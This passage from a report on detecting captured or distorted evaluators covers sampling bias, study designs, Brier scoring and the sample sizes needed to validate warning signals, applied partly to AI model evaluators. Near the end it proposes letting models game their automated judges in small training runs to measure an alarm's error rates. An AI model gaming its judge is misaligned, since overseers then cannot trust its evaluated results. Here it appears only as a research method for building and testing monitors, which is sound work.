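In 1999, IMF staff began tracking several crisis-prediction models in real time. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, called the results mixed. One long-range model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear, and two short-range private-sector models generally performed poorly, though all of them had presumably looked good enough on past crises for someone to adopt them. A signal of evaluator capture should also be tested in real time against alternatives, most obviously the opinion of people who know the field.

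### The bias from studying only known failures

Most of what people know about captured evaluators comes from scandals, so a signal's false-alarm rate is unknown. Boettiger and Hastings identified another bias that can mislead researchers even when they have a comparison group.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that usually recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a critical number. Conditions stayed constant, so nothing was driving the population towards collapse, but 266 runs collapsed by chance. For each of these runs, they calculated two popular warning signals over the period just before the collapse: rising variance and rising autocorrelation. Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. Many of these runs showed a much stronger upward trend than otherwise identical runs that survived.

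There was no deterioration for the signals to detect. A population that dies out by chance must fall a long way quite quickly, and that fall itself raises both statistics. If the researchers had studied only the collapses, they would have credited the signals with predicting them. A manager could not have used those predictions, because a population at that stage was still more likely to recover than to die out.

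Suppose a sound evaluator makes three lenient errors in a row by bad luck, and the third lets through a product that fails badly. A researcher who collects scandals will include this evaluator, and a signal that tracks recent leniency will seem to have predicted the scandal. But the same errors caused both the alarm and the scandal, and the evaluator's next 20 findings might all be good.

Cutting off the data earlier doesn't reliably solve the problem for populations, because nobody knows exactly when the decline began. The problem is easier to solve for evaluators because their findings are separate documents, so a researcher can leave out the finding that caused the scandal and any others the same team produced at about the same time. A better solution is to choose evaluators before anyone knows which of them will fail. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments because they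 include the cases where nothing happened.

Edison raises a related problem with research on currencies, where samples usually include only countries that have had at least one crisis. She expected the bias to be small in a large and varied sample. Studies of evaluators would have smaller samples, and evaluators nobody has accused are the most likely to be missing from them.

Ecologists have since found both false positives and false negatives. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the usual signals but never collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that even fairly simple model populations can collapse without showing any of these signals. They add that people often learn enough about a system to know which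 signals to expect only after it has collapsed. These findings give evaluators reason to test a signal separately in each setting. A signal that works for financial auditors may always be present, or always absent, among AI evaluators with different contracts and habits.

### Four ways to test a signal

The cheapest study would compare evaluators whose judgments were confirmed to be distorted with sound evaluators of the same type, size and period. It can use old records, so results could come within months. Researchers would need to avoid matching evaluators on the signal being tested. For example, if they paired evaluators with the same share of revenue from one client, they couldn't test whether that share is a warning sign. The people reading the records should not know which evaluators failed, or they may find warning signs where they expect them.

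Such a study can estimate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, but it will greatly overstate how often an alarm is correct. With 100 captured and 100 sound evaluators, the invented signal would raise 90 alarms, of which 80 (89%) would be correct. In the real population, where 5% of evaluators are captured, only 30% of alarms would be correct.

Researchers can test a signal without waiting for a scandal by planting defects, like the hidden flaws in the trial outlined for AI evaluators. They must record the signal beforehand, then check whether the flagged evaluators miss more of the flaws. Suppose 20 evaluators each examine models with ten planted flaws in total, and the signal has flagged half of the evaluators. If the flagged evaluators miss 40% of the flaws and the others miss 20%, the difference is about three standard errors if all 200 results are independent. But results from the same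 evaluator are probably correlated, and a moderate correlation of 0.2 would reduce the difference to less than two standard errors.

Planted defects can show that an evaluator missed something but not why. An evaluator that misses 40% of them may be captured, rushed or bad at the work. Researchers could learn more by giving it flawed models from a developer that pays it and from one that doesn't. If it missed 40% of the flaws in both cases, that would suggest a lack of skill. If it missed 40% of the paying developer's flaws and 20% of the other's, that would suggest favouritism. Even then, the staff might sincerely trust a company they know well. This report would still count that as capture, but Carpenter and Moss would want proof of what the company intended.

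An evaluator can also find a flaw and then agree to leave it out of the public report. The body running the test should therefore count how many of the planted flaws appear in the evaluator's working notes and how many appear in its public report. A flaw that appears only in the notes is much better evidence of pressure than one that nobody found.

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a tie causes distortion, and the Gujarat experiment remains the main example. But random assignment can test only what someone can assign, such as who pays or whether to expect a back-check. Nobody can randomly make an inspector friends with a company's managers or make staff afraid to object. Random assignment also measures an average effect, so a strong result would justify changing the payment system but might not help a regulator choose between two evaluators with the same payer.

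Signals that nobody can assign are better tested with forecasts registered in advance. Before any back-checks, researchers would write down the probability that each evaluator will fail them and deposit the list with someone who cannot change it. The Chicago retests came close to this, because Jacob and Levitt helped choose the suspicious classes before anyone had the new results. Registration prevents researchers from trying dozens of signals and reporting the one that happened to fit.

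A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, someone who knew only the base rate would give every evaluator a 5% chance of failure and score 0.0475. Someone who used the signal would give the 27 flagged evaluators a 30% chance and the rest 1%, and score 0.038. The 20% improvement is useful but modest for a signal whose error rates sound impressive.

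Berg and Pattillo point out that a correct warning can look false if governments or their creditors respond to it and so avoid the crisis. A regulator testing forecasts about evaluators could avoid this problem by sealing the forecasts and back-checking work the evaluators have already finished, because a later change in behaviour cannot alter that work.

### How many cases it would take

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need

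1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 confirmed cases

At a base rate of 5%, researchers would have to observe about 1,240 evaluator-years to find 62 cases of capture or metric fixation. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because sound evaluators are common. About 140 sound evaluator-years would be enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within five percentage points.

AI has far too few evaluators for this. Twenty organisations would take 62 years to accumulate 1,240 evaluator-years. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a pilot programme that Connecticut approved in May 2026 can select up to five verification organisations. Five would take 248 years. Researchers would also have to find out which evaluators were captured, which would take 55,800 checks at the earlier calculation's rate of 45 random back-checks per evaluator-year.

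Even the 62 cases may count some evaluators more than once. Capture is by definition lasting, so an evaluator captured this year will probably still be captured next year. If each episode lasted five years, the 62 cases would come from only about 12 evaluators.

A regulator that saves effort by back-checking only the evaluators a signal flags would never find the captured ones the signal missed. In the invented example, it would confirm 8 captured evaluators among the 27 flagged and conclude that the signal had caught every known case. The other two are among the 173 evaluators that nobody checked. If the regulator checked 40 of those at random, it would still have a 59% chance of finding neither. Random back-checks of unflagged evaluators therefore have to continue for years before the regulator can learn much about the signal's sensitivity.

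Smaller studies can still rule out bad signals. If a signal flagged only 1 of 10 confirmed cases, a regulator could drop it. If it flagged 8 of 10, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. That range is too wide for setting penalties, but it is enough to show that the signal has some value, provided it flagged few sound evaluators.

AI evaluators could also borrow evidence from larger fields such as financial auditing, which have many more firms and much longer records. Error rates from those fields would be only a starting guess, because AI evaluators' circumstances differ. For example, an AI evaluator's dependence on access has no close equivalent in most of the ratings and audit studies, so evidence about fees may be of little use in assessing it.

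Automated judges provide many more cases for testing a signal, because a developer can repeat a training run as often as it can afford to. Technology companies already test their short-term measures on this scale. Amudala cites research at Netflix that compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days across 200 experiments containing 1,098 variations. The two were consistent 95% of the time, and 79% of the decisions to launch a change based on the early figures were right. A developer could run several hundred small training runs, let the model game its judge in some of them, and measure an alarm's error rates within weeks. It would still have to check that those rates hold for its largest models, which it can't afford to train hundreds of times.

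This shortcut isn't available for human evaluators. But whenever a regulator orders a back-check because of an unproven signal, the result also adds to the evidence about that signal.

The table lists the best test that each family of signals has had so far and the study that would add most.

| Family of signals | Best validation so far | Missing study |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, jobs and access | Gujarat's random assignment, which changed payment and checking together | Random assignment of the payer alone, with planted flaws in AI models |
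| Scope, rules and dissent | Case histories such as Boeing's 2016 staff survey, without sound evaluators for comparison | The same anonymous survey at many evaluators, followed by back-checks of all of them |
| Patterns in published findings | Chicago's retests, which included comparison classes | Registered forecasts based on AI evaluators' task-level results, followed by repeat tests of flagged and unflagged work |
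| Optimisation against automated judges | EvalStop's error rates, which its own developers measured | Independent replication on other models, with thresholds fixed beforehand |
| Back-checks | Repeat measurements in Gujarat and road tests of diesel cars | A study of how often two sound teams disagree about the same AI model |
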